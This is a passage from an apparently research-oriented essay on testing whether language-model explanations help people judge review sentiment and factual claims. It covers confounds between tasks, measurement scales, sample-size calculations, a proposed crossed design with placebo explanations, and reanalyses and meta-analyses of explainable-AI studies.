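- Replacing "laughed" with "yawned" shows which word decided the model's label, but she already knew that the laugh was the case for "positive".
- A written rationale can give a reason for weighing the laugh more heavily, for instance that the reviewer ends on it. A rationale for "negative" could argue just as smoothly that one good evening doesn't excuse a thin plot.
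- A similar review with its correct label may be the most informative. If another reviewer complained about the plot, enjoyed the film anyway and gave it eight stars out of ten, she learns how reviewers tend to score such films.

An experiment that leaves out mixed reviews can't detect what a similar review adds here.

### Few tests of written rationales

Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 tests whether a language model's written rationale helps people judge sentiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, lists only one study under movie reviews. Recent work on sentiment mostly examines the models' labels. For example, *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness* (Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig, 2026) used 28,900 product reviews and an experiment with 1,063 people, and found that how well a model recovered the intended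 star rating depended on how emotional the text was.

A small check in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) suggests that the label alone can save time. Two annotators judged the sentiment and emotions in short texts, first with a language model's labels visible and then without them. Working without the labels took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. This is weak evidence because the check involved only two people and no rationales. Some of the agreement may also have come from copying the model.

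Results from other tasks suggest caution about relying on explanations to help people judge sentiment. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Rationales for or against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people could have relied on their own knowledge, as they can when judging the sentiment of a review. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time.

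In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues tested a language model's explanations on another text-classification task, asking 95 people to identify who wrote a text. No kind of explanation improved overall accuracy. Those readers didn't know which features of style to look for, whereas readers of a mixed review know what counts as praise and complaint but may disagree about which outweighs the other. A rationale could influence that judgment a great deal, but only a study with the reviewers' own ratings could show whether it brought readers closer to those ratings.

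## Why a difference between the tasks is hard to interpret

Suppose a study finds that written rationales raise people's scores by ten percentage points on claims and by five on reviews. A natural conclusion is that the rationales convey more about the model's decisions on claims. This follows only if several premises hold:

1. The scores measure how well people understand the model, so they come from a test in which people predict its answers.
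2. A gain of ten points on claims is larger than a gain of five points on reviews.
3. The difference isn't an accident of which people took part and which items they saw.
4. The claims and the reviews don't differ in any other way that affects how much people improve.
5. People improved because of what the rationales revealed about the model, not because they learned facts or because any explanation would have had the same effect.

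Researchers can secure the first premise by choosing the right test. The others are much harder to secure.

### What else changes with the task

| What differs | Reviews | Claims | Possible effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy without help | 82% on the beer reviews of Bansal and colleagues | 59% in the study by Si and colleagues | Readers have less room to improve on reviews |
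| Model's accuracy | 84% in the same study | 78% in the same study | Copying the model helps more where it is far better than the reader |
| Length of text | A sentence or several hundred words | A sentence, sometimes with pages of evidence | A short explanation saves more work on a long text |
| Supplied evidence | Usually in the review | Often missing | An explanation can supply a missing fact about a claim |
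| Quality of the explanation | A few words may be enough | It may have to connect two texts | One method can suit one task better |
| Leakage | "Had a good time" gives away the label | Marking "physics" doesn't show which way it counts | Highlights can give away more labels on reviews |
| Motivation and prior belief | Few people care whether a stranger liked a film | People may want a claim to be true | Readers may reject good reasons or accept bad ones |

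The gap between the model's accuracy and the reader's matters a great deal when people make their own decisions with the model's help. In the study by Si and colleagues, copying ChatGPT's verdicts on claims would have raised a person's accuracy by about 19 points, while copying the model on the beer reviews would have raised it by about two. An explanation that only persuaded people to copy the model would therefore seem to work far better on claims than on reviews.

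The gain also depends on which items researchers choose. If people responded to rationales as they did in the study by Si and colleagues, the same kind of rationale would raise accuracy by about 6 points on a set of claims where the model was right half of the time, and by about 24 points on a set where it was right 95% of the time.

Using the same method for both tasks doesn't guarantee explanations of equal quality. Five highlighted words can cover most of a one-line review but almost none of a long document. A researcher could instead pick the best format for each task, as Bansal and colleagues did with highlights for reviews and short arguments for law questions, but the comparison would then mix the effects of task and format.

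The number of possible answers also affects how often people accept a model's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided two-answer tasks such as sentiment classification in their research on over-reliance because a person who guesses at random accepts half of the model's wrong answers. In their mazes, which had four possible exits, that person would accept a quarter. In a study with two labels for reviews and three for claims, random guessing would lead people to accept 50% of the model's wrong answers on reviews and 33% on claims.

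Readers' beliefs are harder to equalize across the two tasks than labels are. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should state and measure the intuitions readers bring to a task. For fact-checking, this could mean asking people what they believe about a claim before they see the model's verdict.

These differences can bias the comparison in either direction. Missing evidence can make explanations look more informative on claims, and leakage can do the same on reviews. The true difference in what people learn about the model could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one, or even reversed.

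### The ranking depends on the scale

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on reviews and from 60% to 70% on claims. Which task gains more depends on how one measures the gain:

| Measure | Reviews | Claims | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 10 | Claims |
| Share of headroom | 5 of 10 points, or 50% | 10 of 40 points, or 25% | Reviews |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 1.6 | Reviews |

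The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without the explanation:

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.90/0.10} \approx 2.1, \qquad \frac{0.70/0.30}{0.60/0.40} \approx 1.6.$$

All three measures correctly describe the same four scores. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a similar example with simulated data about a mentoring program. The program cut the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. It prevented more resignations per hundred people among on-site workers, but it prevented a larger share of the resignations that would have happened among remote workers.

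Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale to suit the question. An editor who wants to prevent as many mistakes as possible should use percentage points, because the explanation prevents 100 mistakes per thousand claims and only 50 per thousand reviews. But someone who wants to know how much the explanation conveys about the model is asking about a change in the reader's mind, which the scores reflect only indirectly.

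To compare what people learned from explanations on the two tasks, a researcher has to assume how learning affects accuracy. For example, if an informative explanation doubles the odds of a right answer, accuracy would rise from 60% to 75% on claims and from 90% to about 95% on reviews. The explanation would be equally informative on both tasks by this standard, but the gain in percentage points would be about three times as large on claims.

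Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed this problem in psychology experiments that compare how fast people forget under two conditions. A larger drop in scores under one condition doesn't establish that people lost more information, because nobody knows exactly how stored information translates into correct answers.

The problem also affects scores that aren't near 0% or 100%. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

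Some differences between the tasks stay in the same direction on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. This is true when an explanation raises scores on claims and lowers them on reviews. It is also true when both tasks start from the same score. For example, if readers start at 70% on both and reach 80% on claims but 75% on reviews, claims gain more in percentage points, in share of the possible improvement and in odds. This is a strong reason to match the items on how well people do without an explanation, although researchers still have to assume that a given amount of learning changes the score equally on both tasks.

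### How many judgments a study needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. They also commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. To detect a rise in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ under these rules, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

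independent judgments in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 70% to 75%, $n$ is about 1,250, or 2,500 judgments in total.

Comparing the gains on the two tasks requires four groups, because people judge each task with and without the explanation. Each group's score has its own random error. Because there are four errors instead of two, each group has to be twice as large as it would be for measuring a single gain. Detecting a five-point difference between the gains therefore takes about 2,500 judgments per group. The total is 10,000, four times as many as for detecting a single five-point gain.

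The difference between two gains may well be smaller than the gains themselves. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) considers a difference half the size of the average effect. If the average gain is 5 points and the gains differ by 2.5, a study would need about 40,000 judgments to detect the difference. A study with 80% power to detect the average gain would have only 10% power to detect the difference, and any significant difference it found would be, on average, more than three times too large.

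Opposite effects are easier to detect, so *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* groups its sample-size recommendations by the shape of the difference. If an explanation raised scores by 5 points on claims and lowered them by 5 on reviews, the effects would differ by 10 points, and about 2,500 judgments in total would be enough to detect that difference.

Most of the studies described so far were much smaller than this. Si and colleagues collected 320 judgments per group. A study with groups of that size would detect a rise from 70% to 75% less than a third of the time. It would have 80% power to detect a difference between two gains only if that difference were at least about 14 points.

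Testing each task separately and finding that the explanation had a significant effect on only one is not a test of the difference between them, as explained on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. In Hase and Bansal's results, for example, LIME's word weights reliably improved predictions on income records (by 11.3 points, ±8.8) but not on movie reviews (1.0 point, ±9.6). The gains differ by 10.3 points, with an interval of about ±13 if the two results are treated as independent, so the interval includes zero.

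### Repeated judgments of the same items by the same people

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but few researchers recruit a new person for every judgment. If one person is careful and another isn't, 20 answers from each contain less information about readers in general than 40 answers from 40 people. When each person gives $m$ answers and the correctness of any two of them has a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

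$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is 1.95. That raises the 1,250 judgments per condition to about 2,440, from 122 people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, which tested designs for rating computer-written summaries, found in 2021 that statistical power dropped sharply when the same number of judgments came from fewer people.

Items cause a similar problem because an explanation helps more on some than on others. Suppose its true benefit varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a study used 50 reviews, the 95% interval for the average benefit on reviews in general would be at least ±5.5 points, no matter how many people took part. The study would need at least 125 reviews to detect an average benefit of 5 points with 80% power. It would need at least 250 reviews and 250 claims to detect a 5-point difference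 between the tasks, because both sets add error.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that adding people can't make up for too few items. They recommend analyzing both the people and the items as random samples. Hase and Bansal similarly resampled both people and items repeatedly to calculate their intervals. They also gave everyone the same items within each type of data, which made the groups easier to compare but widened the intervals.

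Language researchers often use too few items in their experiments. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments from a 2019 conference in which people rated the output of language systems on a scale. It reports that 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. Using a fixed set of items can also change a study's conclusion. When Lai and colleagues grayed out odd words in highlighted movie reviews, people did better on random sets of reviews but not on a fixed set of 20.

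### A design that would support the inference

A better study would use the same language model and method of explanation for both tasks, such as written rationales with the same maximum length. The researchers would randomly assign people to conditions. They would test what people learn about the model with a forward test like Hase and Bansal's, in which people practice on some items and then predict the model's labels for new ones without explanations.

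The researchers would first ask a separate group to judge a large pool of reviews and claims without help. They would then choose items so that readers were equally accurate on both tasks and the model was right on half the items in each. They should match readers' accuracy between tasks separately for the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

If only ten people judge each review when the items are chosen, some reviews will look hard because those people were careless. Readers in the main study will find these reviews easier, so the two tasks will not match in difficulty. The researchers should therefore check the match again with the people in the main study who get no explanation.

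Both tasks would have the same four conditions, which makes this a crossed design:

| Condition | What people see during practice |
|---|---|
| Label only | The item and the model's label |
| Evidence only | The same, with the evidence that settles the item |
| Placebo | The same as evidence only, with text that looks like an explanation but gives no reason |
| Explanation | The same as evidence only, with the model's rationale |

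For claims, the evidence would be the passage the model used. For reviews, it could be the sentences that people consider most telling, quoted without mentioning the model. Comparing an evidence-only condition with a label-only condition would show how much the evidence helps by itself.

The placebo separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing explanations with no explanation is a flawed test because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false makes people more satisfied. Past results with placebos vary. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebo explanations made people agree with an AI more often, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

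In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use with placebo explanations, using language models in place of human readers. The real explanations made the language models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks. The placebos showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

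Showing people the explanation of a different item wouldn't work well as a placebo for claims, because they would notice a rationale about Neptune's moons under a claim about Marie Curie. A better placebo might be "The model compared the claim with the evidence and concluded that the claim is false." For a review, the sentence could refer to the reviewer's opinion instead.

The key result would be how the difference between the explanation and placebo conditions compares across the two tasks. If that difference were larger for claims, neither the evidence nor simply seeing an explanation could account for it. A rationale might still make the evidence easier to understand, so the researchers could add the swapped rationale described earlier, written by a different model that reached the same verdict.

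To detect a five-point difference, the study would need eight groups of 2,500 independent judgments, or 20,000 in total. If each person made 20 predictions and the correlation were 0.05, this would rise to about 39,000 predictions from 1,950 people. At two minutes each and the minimum of $14 an hour that Si and colleagues paid, wages would come to about $18,000, not counting the practice items or the first group of readers. This is expensive for a single experiment, but affordable.

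Before spending money on a study, Guo and colleagues suggest estimating how much better an ideal reader could do than actual readers do without the explanation. This resembles headroom but uses the best achievable score instead of 100%, which matters when some labels are wrong or some reviews are ambiguous. If readers have little to gain on one of the tasks, even an excellent explanation will seem useless there.

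### Two tasks are a sample of two

Researchers can randomly assign people to claims or reviews, but they can't randomly decide whether a text is a claim or a review. Matching the claims and reviews removes only the differences researchers think to measure. Matching them on difficulty also makes the items less typical, because the study would have to use unusually hard reviews, unusually easy claims or both. The results might not apply to ordinary reviews such as "I laughed all the way home".

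A second study with new reviews and claims would show whether the result depended on the chosen items. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends sampling new items as well as new people. But even a successful replication would confirm only that this explanation method revealed more about this model on claims than on reviews.

Researchers usually want a broader conclusion, for instance that explanations reveal more when the evidence lies outside the text. Comparing one task of each kind can't establish this. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks whose evidence lies in the text. Two such tasks chosen at random would differ by 5 points or more about half the time. A 5-point difference between reviews and claims is therefore weak evidence that the location of the evidence matters.

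Researchers could address this problem by testing several tasks of each kind. They could test insult detection and topic classification alongside reviews, and trivia questions and other tasks that require outside facts alongside claims. They could also change one feature within a single task, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did when they varied the size of the mazes. For example, they could compare "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" with "Marie Curie, whose two Nobel Prizes were in physics and chemistry, won both of them in physics". The second claim contains the evidence against it, so readers would find it easier to judge. Researchers would still have to match the two sets of claims on difficulty, but the subject and the correct answer would stay the same.

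## What comparisons across tasks have found

No published study seems to have used the same procedure to test people on both true/false claims and positive/negative reviews, let alone the crossed design described above. The evidence about how the two tasks differ comes from separate studies of each task, comparisons between other pairs of tasks, and averages over many experiments.

Brandl and Eberle come closest, because they had the same four models mark evidence in film-review sentences and in climate claims. They compared the models' marks with people's marks but didn't ask anyone to use the models' marks. They also point out that the texts have different purposes. Film reviewers write to express an opinion and justify a rating, which makes the words that convey the opinion easy to find, whereas the Wikipedia writers weren't trying to settle a particular claim, such as one about polar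 bears.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped a great deal in the law-question experiment by Cohen and colleagues. A companion experiment used visual puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver must work out the pattern and choose the right panel. One hundred people, in five groups of 20, tried ten hard puzzles each. As with the law questions, the AI was right on six of the ten.

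People without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and none of the additions to the answer made a reliable difference. People who also read a written explanation solved about 57%, so the explanation added at most 3.5 percentage points to the answer alone. On the law questions, it added 24 points. This difference of at least 20 points between the two tasks is about three standard errors if the judgments are independent, so it is unlikely to be chance.

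The two groups differed most on the AI's mistakes. People who read explanations corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers to law questions but only 16.2% of the wrong answers to puzzles, probably because a law question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line. An explanation of a puzzle has to describe shapes, and a wrong description may be hard to notice. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 explained the law questions, so better explanations could account for some or all of the gap.

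In another puzzle experiment, 27 people answered three times: before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence on a five-point scale changed little, from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 and their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%.

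These experiments suggest that one kind of explanation can be very useful on one task and almost useless on another. They don't indicate whether explanations would be more useful for checking claims or classifying reviews, because a puzzle and a law question each contain everything the solver needs.

### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much people could gain on a task before anyone tests an explanation. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each correct answer, and who always makes the best choice. Her expected score depends on what she can see:

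- $R_\varnothing$ is her score when she knows only how common each label is.
- $R_X$ is her score when she can also read the item.
- $R_H$ is her score when she can't read the item but sees what people answered without an explanation.

Two differences between these scores matter here:

$$\text{value of an explanation} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \text{value beyond what people know} = R_X - R_H.$$

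The first is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain. It is the same for every explanation used in a given task, because an explanation that a program computes from the text can at best help people use what the text already contains. The second is the part of that gain that people have not yet achieved on their own.

The researchers compare particular explanations by giving the ideal decision-maker both people's answers and the explanation $Z$, then calculating $R_{H,Z} - R_H$. This difference is how much the explanation adds to people's answers if nobody goes back to the text.

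Suppose half of a set of beer reviews are positive, and an explanation reveals only the model's label. People label 82% of the reviews correctly, the model labels 84% correctly, and their errors are independent. By itself, the explanation raises the ideal decision-maker's score from 50% to 84%. If she already has people's answers, it raises her score only from 82% to 84%, because her best choice when people and the model disagree is the model's label. On the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the model 87%, the same explanation would add 36 points to the score she gets from people's answers.

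Every review in real data is unique, so a decision-maker with a record of all of them would always be right. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping similar reviews and similar explanations, then checking that what the decision-maker learns from one part of the data also holds for the rest. Their estimates therefore depend partly on the grouping.

### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two experiments described earlier, Lai and Tan's on fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' on beer and book reviews. They treated the people who saw the AI's output without an explanation as the baseline.

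For the hotel reviews, the ideal decision-maker could gain at most about 50 points of accuracy. The baseline group's answers captured only about 10 of these, leaving roughly 40. Highlights and similar examples contained information worth between 26% and 39% of that remainder, or about 10 to 15 points. The remaining information was in the reviews themselves, so an explanation could deliver it only by helping people read the reviews better.

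For the product reviews, people's answers already contained nearly all the information in the explanations. One-sided highlights on the book reviews conveyed information equal to about half of the whole gain by themselves, but people already had most of it. Those highlights were also the only explanation that added noticeably to people's answers.

The table shows how much each explanation actually changed people's accuracy.

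| Reviews | Explanation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Highlights | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Hotel | Similar examples | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotel | Highlights on random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book | One-sided highlights | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Book | Two-sided highlights | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Book | Adaptive highlights | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Book | Expert's phrases | 0 (−1 to 1) |
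| Beer | One-sided highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer | Two-sided highlights | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Beer | Adaptive highlights | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer | Expert's phrases | 0 (−1 to 1) |

I think the method accounts well for the sentiment results. People who saw the model's label and confidence had little left to learn, and the explanations provided little of that remaining information. Guo and colleagues did their analysis years after the experiment, but they write that a similar analysis beforehand would have predicted these results. The method doesn't account for the two-point loss with two-sided highlights on beer reviews, because a lack of useful information can explain why an explanation doesn't help but not why it does harm.

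The method accounts less well for the gains on hotel reviews. Highlights on random words contain no information about whether a review is fake, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for real highlights. The random highlights probably helped because they made people follow the model more often. People had a lot of room to improve, but the information in the explanations may have produced only a small part of the improvement.

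The baselines also favor the hotel explanations, because people in the hotel baseline saw only the model's label, while people in the sentiment baseline also saw its confidence in each label. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw the label and a statement of the model's accuracy did slightly better than people who saw the label and highlights, so the highlights' 10-point gain disappears when measured against that group. Some of the contrast between the two experiments may therefore come from the baselines rather than the tasks.

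The estimates of what the hotel explanations contained may also be inaccurate, because Lai and Tan's published data didn't include the explanations people saw, and Guo and colleagues recreated them from the original instructions. This doesn't affect the measured changes in accuracy.

Guo and colleagues use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's view that explanations help to the extent that they let people check an answer. A statement of a model's overall accuracy doesn't let people check any particular answer, but it can improve decisions by showing them how much to rely on the model. The group that saw such a statement in Lai and Tan's experiment seems to be an example. However, Fok and Weld were mainly explaining when a person and a model together do better than either alone, and this group's accuracy remained well below the model's 87%.

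The reanalysis's logic also applies to claim checking, which it doesn't cover. People in the study by Si and colleagues judged 59% of claims correctly without help, so they had about as much room to improve as people judging hotel reviews. A rationale can also add facts that aren't in the claim, and then $R_X$ is no longer an upper limit for a reader who sees only the claim. We should therefore expect explanations to raise accuracy more on claims than on ordinary reviews, even if readers learn nothing about the model from either.

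Researchers could use the same method to study simulatability by treating the model's hidden label as the correct answer. The baseline would be people's predictions of that label without explanations. But an explanation that leaked the label would look extremely valuable, so researchers would still need the controls that Hase and Bansal used.

### Averages over many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers usually convert each result to a standardized mean difference (SMD), which divides the gain in average accuracy by the spread of people's scores:

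$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average with explanation} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation of people's scores}}.$$

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79). When they were compared with people who saw only the predictions, the SMD was 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), so most or all of the benefit may have come from the predictions.

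In the first comparison, the SMD was 0.72 for text (0.50 to 0.93) and 0.01 for tables of personal details (−0.24 to 0.26). Because this comparison is with people working alone, it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, so the difference doesn't show that explanations work better on text.

Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence score as an explanation. On the beer reviews, the largest effect (1.19) was for people who saw the model's confidence but no highlights.

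All eight results for tables come from two articles, and 14 of the 23 for text come from one article by Bansal and colleagues, so the evidence is narrower than the number of results suggests. None of the text tasks is claim checking. The meta-analysis doesn't compare kinds of text task, but it lists every result, so readers can group them by task. The last column below is a simple average of the listed SMDs.

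| Text task | Results | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI and explanations | Average SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments | 3 | 54.4% | 51.8% to 52.6% | −0.29 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 5 | 87.5% | 90.5% to 92.0% | 0.58 |
| Guessing professions from biographies | 3 | 63.5% | 72.4% to 73.4% | 0.65 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 5 | 82.0% | 87.5% to 89.5% | 0.87 |
| Law questions | 4 | 58.0% | 68.0% to 70.0% | 0.98 |
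| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 3 | 60.4% | 70.5% to 74.0% | 1.44 |

The text tasks differ from one another by up to 1.73, more than twice the difference between text and tables. Knowing that a task uses text therefore does little to predict how much people will gain from an AI's help. Even the two sentiment tasks, which used the same procedure and the same kinds of explanation, differ by 0.29.

The SMD can also be misleading. People given one-sided explanations scored 6 points higher than unaided people on the beer reviews and 10.5 points higher on the law questions, yet the SMDs are almost the same (0.91 and 0.88). Scores varied more on the law questions, partly because each person answered only 20 of them, compared with 50 reviews, so luck affected each score more. Asking more questions would have raised the SMD even if the explanations had helped no more.

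This meta-analysis includes only one text task that compares predictions with and without explanations, which is spotting toxic comments. The three standardized mean differences for that task are −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. These results provide no evidence about sentiment classification or fact-checking, and hardly any about text tasks in general.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People who used decision support from explainable AI (XAI) performed better than unaided people, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) across 4,589 participants. Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's predictions was smaller, with an SMD of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) across 7,706 participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about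 one point.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment had begun. In the comparison with predictions alone, the SMD was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not reliably different from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. In the comparison with unaided people, the low-risk studies had the larger effect (0.62, against 0.37 for studies with some concerns).

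Haag also compared measures of feature importance, such as highlights, with counterfactual explanations and similar examples, and found no significant difference. This may be because the best kind of explanation depends on the task, so averaging over tasks hides the differences. Haag discusses a theory of this sort, in which people perform better when the form of the information fits what the task requires, but the meta-analysis doesn't test that theory or compare kinds of text task.

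The results comparing predictions plus explanations with predictions alone were fairly consistent. Statistical tests attributed about 50% of the variation between them to real differences and the rest to chance. After Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the share attributed to real differences fell to 15%, and the average effect barely changed. For most of these tasks, explanations seem to add about the same small amount to a prediction. Fact-checking and sentiment classification may differ less by this measure than they do when researchers compare explanations with no help.

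Both meta-analyses measure decision accuracy. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so the results don't indicate whether explanations help readers understand the model. The meta-analyses also mostly predate explanations written by language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) tested such explanations in a large experiment that varied how persuasive they were. None made people meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. The 24-point gain on law questions is therefore a striking exception, and the experiment that found it is worth repeating with more than 20 people in each group.

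### Summaries, medical suggestions and open-ended behavior

Most uses of language models require more than a choice between two labels. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the simulation test to longer outputs, using news summaries and medical suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an output and an explanation of it. With the explanation in view, it then wrote three related inputs and produced an output for each. People judged whether each statement in the explanation implied anything about a new output and, if so, whether that output matched.

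The explanations were more useful for predicting the summaries than for predicting the medical suggestions. The paper suggests that this kind of test suits tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. An invented example shows a possible reason. If a model explains that its summary starts with the main event and leaves out quotations, a reader can expect the same of its next summary. If it explains that it suggested ibuprofen because ibuprofen reduces fever, the reader learns little about what it will suggest for a rash.

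By this reasoning, reviews look more like the skill and claims more like the knowledge. The rationale "the last clause outweighs the complaints" might help a reader predict the model's label for another mixed review. The rationale "Curie's 1911 prize was in chemistry" helps with other claims about Curie, but not with a claim about Neptune. Explanations could therefore improve decision accuracy more on claims, where they supply facts, and simulatability more on reviews, where they supply rules.

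This is only a hypothesis. In Hong and Roth's yes/no test, explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the next question. But Hase and Bansal found no reliable improvement when people predicted a model's labels for movie reviews, although the explanations they tested weren't rules written in ordinary sentences. Comparing two generation tasks also can't show that skill and knowledge caused the difference, nor could comparing one set of claims with one set of reviews.

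The measure also differs, because the people judging summaries could see the new output. They checked whether the explanation matched it instead of predicting the output first. A statement such as "the summary starts with the main event" may be true of nearly every news summary, in which case a reader could have predicted it without the explanation. To test this, researchers would need a group that predicts the same features of the output without seeing the explanation.

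Without an explanation, readers would probably predict a model's summary less accurately than its label on either classification task. A reader can often match a sentiment model's label just by judging the review herself, but she is very unlikely to write the same summary as a model. An explanation could therefore improve her predictions more for summaries, so a disappointing result on easy reviews is weak evidence that explanations of longer outputs will fail.

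Explanations don't always help, even when a task leaves more room for them to do so. In an August 2026 test on open-ended behavior, explanations from models without special training gave simulators no benefit. Simulators can be poor substitutes for people, so human readers might have done better or worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model whose explanations help with a verdict or a label can also explain what it will do when it has no list of answers to choose from.
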